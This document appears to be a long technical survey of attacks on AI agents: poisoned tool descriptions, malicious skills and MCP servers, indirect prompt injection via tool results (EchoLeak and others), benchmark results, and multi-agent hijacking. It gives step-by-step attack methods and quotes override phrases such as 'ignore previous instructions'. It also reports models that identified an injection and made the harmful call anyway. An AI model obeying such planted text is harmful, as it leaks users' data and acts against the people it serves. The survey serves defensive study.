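An attacker who runs a tool may only need agents to choose it over its competitors. The tool then receives whatever the user wanted processed, while the user sees a suitable-sounding tool doing the job. ToolHijacker, an attack by Shi and colleagues, was an early demonstration. The attacker must be able to publish one tool in the library, but needs no access to the other tools, the retriever or the model.

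ToolHijacker builds the description from two parts. The first resembles the requests that users are likely to make, so that the retriever ranks the tool highly. The second persuades the model to choose it. Since the attacker cannot see the real system, they practise on a substitute with invented tools, sample requests and a model of their own. The aim is to find the description t that maximises this share:

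(1/m) × Σ 1[E(q<sub>i</sub>, D<sub>k</sub> with t in the library) = t]

E is the substitute model's choice, and the bracket equals 1 when the model picks the attacker's tool for sample request q<sub>i</sub> and 0 otherwise. Shi and colleagues used five sample requests. In one version of the attack, a second language model repeatedly rewrote the persuasive part, and the best rewrites went on to the next round.

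They then tested the resulting descriptions on other models, with 700 differently worded requests per tool library. GPT-4o chose the attacker's tool 96.43% of the time in a library of 199 genuine tools and 85.14% of the time in one of 9,650. Both parts of the description were necessary. In one task, the tool was chosen 99% of the time with the complete description. With only the part written for the retriever, it always reached the shortlist but was chosen just 5% of the time.

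GPT-4o and the other models in that test are old, so the percentages are out of date, but the method does not depend on those models. The part of the description written for the retriever is hard to object to, because an honest developer also wants a description that matches what users ask for.

### How often poisoned descriptions work

The demonstrations on Cursor showed that tool poisoning was possible, and *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often it succeeded. Its 1,348 test cases, built on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, each paired a harmless request with a poisoned tool. Each poisoned description was written to make the model misuse one of the server's legitimate tools. An attack counted as successful if the model produced the harmful call, even if the call would have had no effect.

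The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed an argument in a tool call the user wanted succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Attacks that added an extra call when the user did something related succeeded 26.7% of the time. Models rarely detected the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in under 3% of cases, and most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the attacker's instruction.

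Wang and colleagues also took instructions that an older benchmark had placed in tool outputs and put them in tool descriptions instead. These attacks succeeded at most 0.1% of the time on the model they tested. A good score against poisoned outputs is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe against poisoned descriptions.

They concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their evidence on reasoning supports this, since the attack success rate against Qwen3-32b rose from 23.7% to 58.5% when it reasoned before answering. The evidence on size is mixed, since Qwen3-14b was less vulnerable than the smaller Qwen3-8b. Results from 2026 suggest that the conclusion doesn't hold as a general rule.

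Those results come from Shaikh and Montaruli, who ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in July 2026. They tested each model through the eleven frameworks and directly through OpenAI's API. Every agent had access to five legitimate tools for files and web requests, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 valid runs (22.9%).

"Successful" covers three levels of evidence. In 1,371 runs, the agent made the call the attacker wanted. In another 487, a request reached the researchers' stand-in for the attacker's web address, and in 255 that request contained the secret. Confirmed theft occurred in 2.8% of valid runs, but this probably understates the danger because about half of the successful attacks were calls to the malicious server's own tools. Those tools only recorded the call in the experiment, but a real attacker would have received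 its contents.

The choice of model mattered most:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

No framework had a deliberate defence, but two had accidental ones. Pydantic AI does not allow two tools to be registered under the same name, which blocked the scenarios that imitated a legitimate tool and reduced its rate to 16.6%. AG2 rarely completed the outgoing calls and had a rate of 4.6%. The highest rate was 34.4%, for smolagents, which presents tools to the model as program code. The remaining configurations had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, but they look similar partly because these figures are averages across models. Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points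 among those configurations.

The low rates at the top of the table may understate the risk. Shaikh and Montaruli used published techniques with the same wording for every model, and developers may have trained the newer models on similar examples. An attacker who adapted the wording to Claude Fable 5 might do better than 0.4%. A model may also identify an attack without resisting it. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model described the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

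### Skills and the registries that distribute them

Agents also take text from skills. According to *SkillSieve* (2026), a skill is a folder that normally contains a `SKILL.md` file with a few lines of metadata and plain-language instructions. Some skills also include separate scripts. OpenClaw, an open assistant that people run on their own machines, includes the available skills when it assembles the model's prompt (Xu and Chen, *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, 2026). A skill's text can therefore influence the agent before the user asks for that skill.

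An MCP server at least runs as a separate program. But nothing isolates a skill from the agent's authority, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It warns that a malicious skill can act through any account the agent is logged in to.

Most OpenClaw users get skills from ClawHub, a public registry. *After the Party* (2026) found that the number of visible skills on ClawHub nearly doubled in 91 days during the first half of 2026, and that the top 10% of skills received 46.93% of all downloads. An attacker therefore gains a lot from a high ranking. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) reports that small edits to a skill's instruction file can make the skill easier to find, lead agents to prefer it to an equivalent one, and help malicious instructions get past the registry's review.

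### Two documented cases

The first known malicious MCP server in the wild was a package called postmark-mcp on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. It copied a library of the same name from the email service Postmark, which says it had not published the library on npm. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as advertised, according to Koi Security, which discovered the attack. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the attacker.

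The publisher deleted the package after Koi got in touch, but copies already installed kept working. ReversingLabs, another security company, counted 1,643 downloads. Koi estimated from download figures that between 3,000 and 15,000 emails were exposed. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* notes that this estimate may be too high.

In the second, much larger case, Koi audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and found 341 malicious ones, The Hacker News (2026) reported in February. Of these, 335 belonged to a campaign Koi named ClawHavoc. These skills presented a password-stealing program for Apple computers as something the user had to install first. By 5 February, a further investigation had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Publishing a skill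 required only a `SKILL.md` file and an account more than a week old.

The stealers collected browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for AI services. The number of people who lost data is much harder to establish than the number of skills. Download counts are useless for estimating it because the attackers inflated their own to climb the rankings.

Later counts of malicious skills on ClawHub differ enormously:

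- *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) found that the platform's own signals labelled more than 30% of skills suspicious or malicious.
- *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 among 66,157 skills in a snapshot from 20 April 2026, or 0.9%. By mid-July only 23 of them were still identifiable in the registry.

The higher figure includes anything that raised suspicion, while the lower one includes only cases supported by evidence from running the skill and by a manual check. Neither estimates how likely a user is to install a malicious skill, since that also depends on which skills people download.

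### Is this ordinary supply-chain risk?

These attacks are arguably not specific to AI, since attackers have long published fake packages and poisoned popular ones. In the XZ Utils attack, which Kan and colleagues mention, a maintainer spent about two years earning trust before adding a back door to a widely used Linux library.

The known cases largely support the sceptic's view. The harm in postmark-mcp came from its code, without any deception of the model that called it. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and judged most of them to be "supply-chain abuse translated into the skill setting". Some malicious packages don't involve a model at all. *MAL-2026-5481*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes a fake MCP server for databases that sends details of the machine to an outside address during installation.

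Signatures and scanning, both familiar defences, give some protection against such packages. A digital signature shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. If users had insisted on Postmark's signature, they would have noticed that postmark-mcp lacked it, but a signature cannot reveal that a publisher has turned dishonest, as in a rug pull. Scanning checks the content itself. When Kan and colleagues had a language model review the code of malicious updates, it rejected 98.3% of them, but only 6.7% after a standard tool had scrambled the code to make it unreadable.

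Harmful prose poses a different problem for scanners, because attackers don't need to obfuscate it and honest descriptions also contain instructions. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for suspicious phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios, but it also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, 6 of them because they legitimately referred the model to another tool. The scenarios it missed included instructions phrased as company policy or written in other languages. Descriptions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance requirement succeeded in 66% of runs.

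Screening tool descriptions with a language model can work better than checking them against a list of phrases. In Kan and colleagues' experiment, the reviewing model blocked newly submitted tools with malicious descriptions in 95 of 105 rounds. The rounds covered only three attack goals, however, and the researchers had not written the descriptions to deceive a reviewer. ToolHijacker's descriptions are harder to catch because they read naturally. A filter for unnatural text missed 85.71% of those that a language model had written.

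Scanners on real registries also miss malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously undisclosed ones in three registries that already had security checks. Some malicious skills contain no malicious code, so a code scanner has nothing to find in them.

The sceptic's comparison also assumes that somebody is responsible for checking. Shaikh and Montaruli reported five weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library "is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft answered that an attacker would already have to control an MCP server, which developers should treat as trusted, according to Microsoft's documentation. Trusting a server is reasonable when a company runs it itself, but much less so when a stranger has published it. The maintainers of MCP's software kit said that the host should protect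 against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the host did show the call for review, but the stolen messages were off the edge of the screen.

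## Attacks through tool results, arguments and chains of calls

An uncompromised tool can also return an attacker's text. The code, description and publisher of the security team's `search_logs` tool were all in order when it returned the sentence from the failed login, so checking the tool would not have revealed a problem. The harm began with how the log reader handled that sentence.

### From one result to the next call

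Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, describe this step formally. At step t the agent has a history h<sub>t</sub> and perhaps a separate memory m<sub>t</sub>, from which the model π chooses an action:

a<sub>t</sub> ~ π( · | h<sub>t</sub>, m<sub>t</sub>)

If the action is a tool call, the software adds it to the history with the tool's feedback f<sub>t</sub> and the next observation of the environment, o<sub>t+1</sub>:

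h<sub>t+1</sub> = h<sub>t</sub> ⊕ (a<sub>t</sub>, f<sub>t</sub>, o<sub>t+1</sub>)

Anyone who can write part of f<sub>t</sub> can influence every later choice of tool and arguments until the software drops that text from the context.

In the security team, such an attack could go as follows:

1. The coordinator asks the repair agent to restore access for a business partner whose address the firewall blocks.
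2. The repair agent opens the ticket. It contains an email, supposedly from the partner, that gives a new address.
3. The model changes its plan to use the new address.
4. The agent calls the firewall tool with that address. The tool checks that the agent may change rules and that the address is valid, then lets the attacker in.

A false fact in the right place in the email is enough for the attack to work, and a filter that looks for instructions would miss it.

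Here the attacker changed an argument. Hostile text can also change the agent's goal or the order of its calls:

| What changes | What the coordinator asked for | What the repair agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Restore the partner's access | Creates an administrator account for the attacker |
| Argument | Open the firewall to the partner's address | Opens it to the attacker's address |
| Order | Allow the administrators' address, then block all others | Blocks all others first, which locks out the administrators and the agent itself |

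A changed goal is the easiest to notice, because the calls no longer fit the request. With a changed argument, the agent still calls the expected tool, so a reviewer has to know the right address to see the problem. In the last row, both calls and all their arguments are correct for the coordinator's task, and a check that examines each call separately would approve them in either order.

### Permitted calls that are harmful together

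Data theft usually takes several calls, each of which the agent is allowed to make. Suppose a manager's assistant agent can search the company's documents, read incoming mail and send mail. A stranger's email asks for the latest salary list. The agent reads the email, finds the list and sends it to the stranger. The harm comes from data moving between calls, which a permission on a single tool does not cover.

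Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker controls, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them stops the theft:

| What the company removes | Why the theft fails | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The agent has nothing secret to send | Make it send spam or false statements |
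| Untrusted text | The stranger's request never reaches the model | Nothing by this route |
| Ways to send data out | The salary list stays inside the company | Mislead the manager, or damage files if the agent can edit them |

For the attack to work, the agent must find the salary list and read the hostile email, in either order, before it sends anything. A company could therefore let the agent use all three abilities but block sending once untrusted text has entered the context.

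The last column also shows the limits of the rule. An attacker who wants to delete files needs only an agent that reads the attacker's text and has permission to delete them, even if that agent has no access to private data and no way to send data out.

Stopping an agent from leaking data is hard because email is only one of many routes. Data can also leave in the address of a web page that the agent opens, in an image that the user's browser loads, or in a comment on a public site. Atlassian, which makes Jira and Confluence, lets organisations restrict web search by its AI agent Rovo. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a demonstration in which Rovo bypassed those restrictions and leaked Jira tickets and Confluence documents to the attacker's server logs.

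### Three demonstrated leaks

EchoLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's mail and files. It was a zero-click attack, meaning that the victim did not have to open a link or a file. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, trace it to a single email that got past several protections in turn:

1. The attacker sent an email whose instructions read as if they were meant for the human recipient. Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection let it through.
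2. The recipient later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. Following the email, the model wrote private data into the address of an image. It used a form of link that Copilot's filter for outside links did not recognise.
4. The user's browser loaded the image automatically. The request went through a Microsoft Teams address that the page's security rules allowed, and from there the data reached the attacker.

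Displaying Copilot's answer was enough to send data out, so the attack did not need a separate tool for sending. The security company Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Willison noted in June that Microsoft had rolled out a fix. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle; it affected a real product but has no known victims.

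The GitHub MCP leak, which Invariant Labs demonstrated in May 2025, needed no software flaw. GitHub stores software projects in public and private repositories, and anyone can file an issue (a report of a problem) in a public one. Using repositories they had set up for the test, the researchers planted instructions in a public issue. When the user asked an agent to look through the open issues, the agent read the planted text, fetched information from the user's private repositories, and published it in a proposed change to the public one. GitHub's server carried out each call correctly, because the user's access key covered both kinds of repository. A key limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak.

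Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, had a list of trusted web addresses to which its Agentforce agents could connect. Noma Security reported in September 2025 that one domain on the list had expired and that its researchers had bought it for about five dollars. To demonstrate the attack, they hid instructions in the description field of a web contact form for potential customers. When an employee asked the agent to deal with the enquiry, the agent looked up other customers' details and put them in the address of an image on the researchers' domain. Salesforce regained the domain and tightened its enforcement of the list.

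All three attacks used channels meant to receive text from strangers, so the companies could hardly have closed them. It would have been more practical to restrict what data the agents could reach or where they could send it. In the Salesforce case, a list of trusted domains did restrict where data could be sent, but it still included a domain whose owner had changed.

Similar flaws still turn up in newer products. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) reports one in Amazon's coding tool Kiro. Crafted files in a project folder could cause sensitive data to leak once the user opened the folder and sent the agent a message.

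### Ordinary flaws in tool servers

Tool servers have the same flaws as other programs. An agent makes some of these flaws easier to reach because it passes the servers text that an outsider may have written.

Command injection is possible when a program inserts an argument into an operating system command without ensuring that the argument is treated only as data. Suppose `search_logs` inserts the machine's name into a shell command. An attacker who gets the log reader to supply a name followed by a second command can run that command on the server, even though the log reader has no tool for running commands. In 2025 the security company JFrog found a command injection flaw in mcp-remote, a widely used program that connects agents to remote MCP servers. The flaw let a malicious server run commands on the user's machine as soon as the user connected.

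Trend Micro reported in 2025 that an example database server from Anthropic, which developers had copied more than 5,000 times, inserted unchecked text into SQL queries. Parameterised queries fix that flaw, but they do not help when a tool accepts a complete query written by the model, because an attacker can then influence the whole command rather than just a value inside it. In that case, the database account's permissions protect the data, and they can be limited to reading a few tables.

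Weak authentication means that a program acts on a request without establishing who made it. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. The agent waited for a click before running any of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check that the click came from the user. Another browser extension could forge the click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. If the user had set Claude to act without asking, this happened silently.

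The Claude for Chrome flaw could be exploited without deceiving the model, so a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would have been just as exposed. Developers can fix such flaws completely, for example by checking that a click is real.

### Running up the bill

An attacker may also want only to waste the agent's resources. Unit 42 found a web page with a hidden instruction to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Google found a subtler attack, a page whose hidden text directed AI readers to a second page that streams text endlessly.

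Repeated tool calls can waste more than one long answer. A hostile server might end every result with a note that the data is incomplete and that the agent should ask again. Each reply looks reasonable, but the model has to read the growing context before every call. If the context starts at c tokens and each call adds r tokens, the model reads this many tokens in n calls:

n × c + r × n(n − 1)/2

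With c = 10,000 and r = 2,000, the model reads 190,000 tokens over ten calls and 10.9 million over a hundred, about 57 times as many. The bill grows more slowly than this because providers charge less for text they have already processed, and agents such as Codex condense a long context.

Limiting an agent's calls or spending also limits the loss from an attack. But an attacker can exploit the limit by misleading the agent into using up its budget on irrelevant work, so that it cannot finish the user's task.

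### What benchmarks measure

*AgentDojo*, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, set the pattern for many later tests. It gives agents separate tools for services such as email and banking, sets them 97 ordinary tasks, and plants instructions in the tools' results for 629 attack tests. It then checks the resulting state to decide whether the attacker's goal was met. Its first results cover models that are now obsolete.

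#### Begun and completed attacks

*WASP* (Evtimov et al., 2025) shows why one success rate is not enough to measure an attack. It tested browsing agents on copies of GitLab and Reddit, where the attacker could post text as an ordinary user. The agents started to follow the attacker's instructions in up to 86% of cases but completed the attacker's goal in at most 17%. Many failed partway through the attack, as they did in ordinary tasks.

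A test that counted only completed attacks would have made these agents look fairly safe, but only because they lacked the skill to finish the attacks they began. A more capable model with the same weakness would complete them. Testers also need to measure both rates because counting every attack an agent began would overstate the damage at the time.

#### Results from 2026

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work through a command line. It combined 40 tasks, such as debugging and deploying software, with 56 attacks, and hid the hostile text in places such as file names, configuration files and terminal output. Each run took place in an isolated container. A language model judged from the record whether the attack had influenced the agent's actions, and automatic checks looked for traces such as a stolen file or a changed password.

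In 26,220 attacks without added defences, the average success rate across 19 models was 19.6% by the judge's count and 15.4% by the automatic checks. These are the results for some of the newer models:

| Model | Attack success, judge | Attack success, automatic checks | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 94.3% |
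| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 42.5% |

GPT-5's row shows that an agent can complete the user's task even when an attack succeeds, so task completion is not enough to judge whether an agent is secure. The model often carried out the planted instructions as if they were a preparatory step and then finished the task, which gave the user little reason to suspect anything. No model openly refused in more than 1.0% of runs. Security-related tasks were no safer as a group than other tasks.

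The lowest figure in the table, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a spending cap cut the model's runs short, which left it less time to do harm. The automatic checks also found more than three times as many successful attacks on this model as the judge did. On a sample of runs reviewed by people, the single judge agreed only moderately with the reviewers (κ = 0.53) and tended to miss compromised runs, while a panel of three models agreed with them much better (κ = 0.92).

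Success also depends on the software around the model. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in their simple harness and repeated them in Claude Code or Codex CLI with the same model and task. Only 102 (22.4%) worked again. Some of that drop may be chance, since an attack that works once can fail when repeated in the same harness. The comparison also leaves out attacks that would work only in Claude Code or Codex CLI. Still, the percentages in the table apply to a model in one particular harness. The models tested are also older than Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, which did well in the July 2026 tests of poisoned tool descriptions.

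The route by which hostile text arrives can matter even more. *LivePI* (2026) tested five models with hostile text from several sources. Group chat messages succeeded against all five. Email succeeded in 2.0–20.0% of cases, and text on Gist, GitHub's service for sharing snippets, worked only against Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 20.0%. The agent software labelled tool outputs as tool results, but it labelled every group member's message as coming from the user. This gave a stranger in the chat the user's authority before the model made any decision, so a better model would not necessarily have helped.

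Fixed tests cannot show what a persistent attacker might achieve. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted only if the agent took the harmful action and met conditions for hiding it from the user. Contestants succeeded 8,648 times and broke every model, with attack success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%.

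Those rates are lower than the ones from *INFUSE*, but the two aren't directly comparable. Attacks had to stay concealed to count, which made success harder, but contestants could see the whole conversation, which made it easier. Attacks that worked against the most robust models also worked in 44–81% of cases against the others, while attacks on weak models rarely succeeded against stronger ones. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would therefore do best to practise on a strong one.

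### Prompt injection outside the laboratory

Several groups have searched the web for prompt injections planted by people other than researchers. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive, along with pages from two search engines for internet-connected machines. They searched for 3,963 typical phrases, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions", and found 31,206 matches, many of them in tutorials and articles about prompt injection. After grouping similar matches and reviewing them, largely by hand, they confirmed 15,387 injections.

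Confirmed injections appeared on 9,676 pages in the web archive, or about eight in every million. Site operators had placed 80.6% of them, often to keep AI systems from using their content or to expose bots. The most common template in the whole collection is an instruction to return random numbers. Such text is technically prompt injection, but few people would consider most of it criminal.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, asking each model to summarise four versions of the web page containing each injection. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, which removes the formatting that shows a passage was hidden. In six runs, a model recognised the injection and followed it anyway. The models only wrote summaries and had no tools, so the test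 is weak evidence of what the same text could do to an agent with access to a bank account.

Google's threat researchers used a similar sequence on successive snapshots of the same archive. They searched for known phrases, had the model Gemini assess the intent, and then reviewed the results by hand. Most of what they found were pranks, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI agents away. A few pages contained instructions to steal data or delete the user's files, but these were crude. Detections in the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

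Both searches start from known phrases, so they find clumsy injections more easily than skilful ones. They might have missed the EchoLeak email, which read like a message to a colleague, and a web crawler would never have seen it because it was in a private mailbox. The figure of eight pages in a million therefore covers only recognisable injections on public pages, not all attacks.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), which starts from suspicious sites, describes twelve cases, including instructions to delete a database and to buy a subscription. The clearest criminal example is a fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses", whose page contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this trick had worked on a real ad-checking system. The most common aim among its detections was irrelevant output (28.6%), followed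 by data destruction (14.2%). These figures classify attempts by their aim and don't measure how many succeeded.

Better evidence of people trying to make money from such attacks appeared in July 2026. Zscaler, a security company, identified two campaigns that hid instructions for AI agents in websites. One was a payment scam, and the other imitated a cryptocurrency platform using a similar-looking address. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the aim was to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

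Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that sellers on closed forums offer criminals programs that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions, starting at about $150 a month. The invitations are the most worrying, because some calendars add them before the recipient accepts, and a mail agent may then summarise them without anyone having opened them. These programs may not always work, though. Proofpoint doubted that an agent would read the instruction in one of the PDFs because of where it was placed.

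Proofpoint has seen little use of these methods in actual attacks so far. It suspects that criminals have kept their old habits because deceiving people still works so well.

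## Attacks on coordination between agents

The log reader's false report about the failed login did no harm by itself, but the coordinator acts on the log reader's reports and can give orders to an agent that changes accounts.

### From a log line to a disabled account

Suppose the outsider wants to lock out the administrator on night duty before breaking in:

1. The outsider attempts a login and types a sentence into the username field. It reads like a colleague's note that someone has stolen the administrator's account and that the team should disable it.
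2. The coordinator asks the log reader for a summary of the night's failed logins. The log reader takes the sentence at face value. It reports that the account is compromised and recommends disabling it.
3. The coordinator receives the report without the log lines behind it. The finding is plausible and comes from the agent responsible for reading logs, so the coordinator orders the repair agent to disable the account.
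4. The repair agent has permission to disable accounts and takes its tasks from the coordinator. It carries out the order.
5. The ticket writer records that the team found a compromised account and disabled it.

No agent exceeded its permissions. The attack combined the outsider's ability to write to the logs with the repair agent's ability to change accounts, which makes it a confused deputy attack spread across several agents. The repair agent never saw the outsider's text, so a filter on its input would have checked only an order written by the coordinator. An investigator would later find a consistent report, order and ticket, although all three originated from one failed login.

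Coordination consists of six steps, and an attacker can abuse each of them:

| Step | What the system takes on trust | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Registering an agent | The agent's name and its description of itself | Imitating a known agent, or hiding instructions in the description |
| Choosing an agent | The skills it claims | Claiming to be the best agent for every task |
| Delegating a task | Messages between agents | Altering or adding messages, or keeping the task going indefinitely |
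| Passing permissions | The authority of whoever started the task | Getting a stranger's request carried out with an administrator's access |
| Returning a report | The agent's account of what happened | Reporting a false finding or a false error |
| Combining reports | The independence of the reports | Feeding the same falsehood to several agents |

### False identities and boastful descriptions

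The security team's developers chose all four of its agents themselves, but agents from different companies need a way to find one another. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard developed by Google, provides one. Each agent publishes an agent card that describes its abilities and gives its address. A host agent, which acts as the coordinator, reads the cards and decides which agent gets each task.

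If the host puts the cards into its model's context, a card can steer the host just as a poisoned tool description can. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates this with instructions hidden in a malicious agent's card. An attacker may not need hidden instructions. The security company LevelBlue describes a rogue agent whose card is written to make the host choose it for every task. The agent would then receive the user's data and could return false results for the host to act on.

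Unit 42 adds that a rogue agent can copy a legitimate agent's name and skills, and that a trusted agent can turn malicious by changing its card later. It recommends cryptographically signed cards. These expose impostors but do not help when someone has subverted a genuine agent. *The Agentic Kill Chain* (Piccardo, Italiano and Martino) describes the same limitation in A2A, which verifies who is making a request but not why. The deceived log reader would pass such a check because its identity is genuine.

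### Messages during a task

Agents may exchange many messages before the user sees an answer. Unit 42 exploited this in an attack it calls agent session smuggling. A financial assistant working for the user asked an outside research assistant for news about the AI market. The research assistant was malicious and asked a series of harmless-looking follow-up questions before answering. The financial assistant's replies revealed its instructions, its tool definitions and the user's earlier conversation. In a second demonstration, the research assistant added requirements to the job, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not ordered.

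A malicious agent can read its target's replies and adapt, whereas the text of a poisoned document is fixed in advance. Unit 42 does not consider the attack a flaw in A2A itself, because any protocol that keeps state across a conversation allows it. Unit 42 had not seen the attack used in the wild.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured a wider range of attacks. They built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents and tested 14 routes of attack, with 50 hostile texts for each. These are some of the results:

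| What the attacker manipulates | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A document that an agent retrieves | 48% |
| An agent's answer to another agent | 36% |
| A message's format, to make it look like a system message | 34% |
| The coordinator's choice of agent | 32% |
| The coordinator's combination of results | 28% |
| A message's length, to push the receiver's instructions out of its context | 28% |
| The path of delegation | 26% |
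| The end of the task, so that the work continues | 24% |

Each figure is the highest among three models, all from 2024. The rates for messages apply only when the sending agent is already compromised, so an attacker who starts with a document has to succeed twice. If the two steps were independent, the top two rates would give a combined chance of 0.48 × 0.36, or about 17%.

Paul and Nandy counted an attack as successful when an agent acted outside its permitted scope. By that standard, the attack on the administrator's account would not be a success.

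The last row of the table concerns endless delegation. In the security team, a report that always ended with a request for confirmation could make the coordinator return to the log reader again and again. This would waste money and expose a model to the outsider's sentence again in each round.

### Permissions that travel with a task

A coordinator usually hands over some authority along with a task. ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to manage support tickets, sells a set of AI agents called Now Assist. Unless an administrator changes the settings, these agents run with the privileges of the person who started the conversation. Agents deployed to the same channel also form a team by default and can pass work to one another. The security company AppOmni used these settings to steal a confidential ticket:

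1. A user who could create tickets, but not read other people's, filed one with hidden aims. Its description told any agent reading it to copy the confidential ticket's text into this one, and to find another agent if it could not do so itself.
2. An administrator gave the ticket to an agent that only sorts and summarises tickets.
3. The software found a second agent on the team that could read and change records.
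4. The second agent, running with the administrator's privileges, copied the confidential text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, AppOmni got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role. ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. AppOmni's Aaron Costello also told The Hacker News (2025) that the problem was "expected behavior" under certain default settings. The attack worked only when the agents' tools could run without a person's approval.

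An attacker can bypass working access controls by planting instructions that an agent reads while serving a privileged user. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested a coordinator directing two agents, one that queried a staff database and one that sent email. The database agent could read employees' social security numbers only when a privileged user was asking. The attacker lacked that privilege but could write to a public part of the database, and planted instructions there. When a privileged user asked a harmless question about a colleague, the database agent read the planted text and fetched the numbers. It then got the coordinator to have the email agent send them to the attacker.

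Naik and colleagues counted a success only if the correct numbers reached the correct address. When the attacker did not know how the database was organised, a leak took this many questions on average:

| Model | Questions per leak |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | No leak |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leak |

The ranges cover three database sizes, and size made little difference. A low rate can still be dangerous, because the planted text stays in place while people keep asking questions. If one question in 500 caused a leak, a company of 100 people who each asked one question a day would leak the data after about five days on average.

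### False reports and control-flow hijacking

A coordinator chooses its next step from what the other agents report. In control-flow hijacking, an attacker manipulates those reports to change which agent acts next. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, did this with a false error message:

1. The user asks the system to show what a file contains.
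2. The coordinator passes the job to an agent that reads files.
3. The file contains what looks like a security error, which states that the file can be viewed only by running it as a program. The agent returns this text as its result.
4. The coordinator treats the error as an obstacle and tells another agent to run the file. The attacker gains remote control of the machine.

The attack takes advantage of a useful ability, since a good coordinator is supposed to find a way around errors. In the main test, a web page led the system to the malicious file. The researchers used two OpenAI models and two Gemini models, all from 2024, though the CrewAI tests used only the OpenAI ones. For comparison, they also tried three older texts for indirect prompt injection:

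| System | How it chooses the next agent | Control-flow hijacking | Older injection texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | A coordinator with a written task list | 58% | 0% |
| AutoGen, Selector | A coordinator | 64% | Not given |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | A fixed order | 58% | 1% |
| CrewAI | A coordinator | 53% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | Its Data Interpreter system | 45% | 0% |

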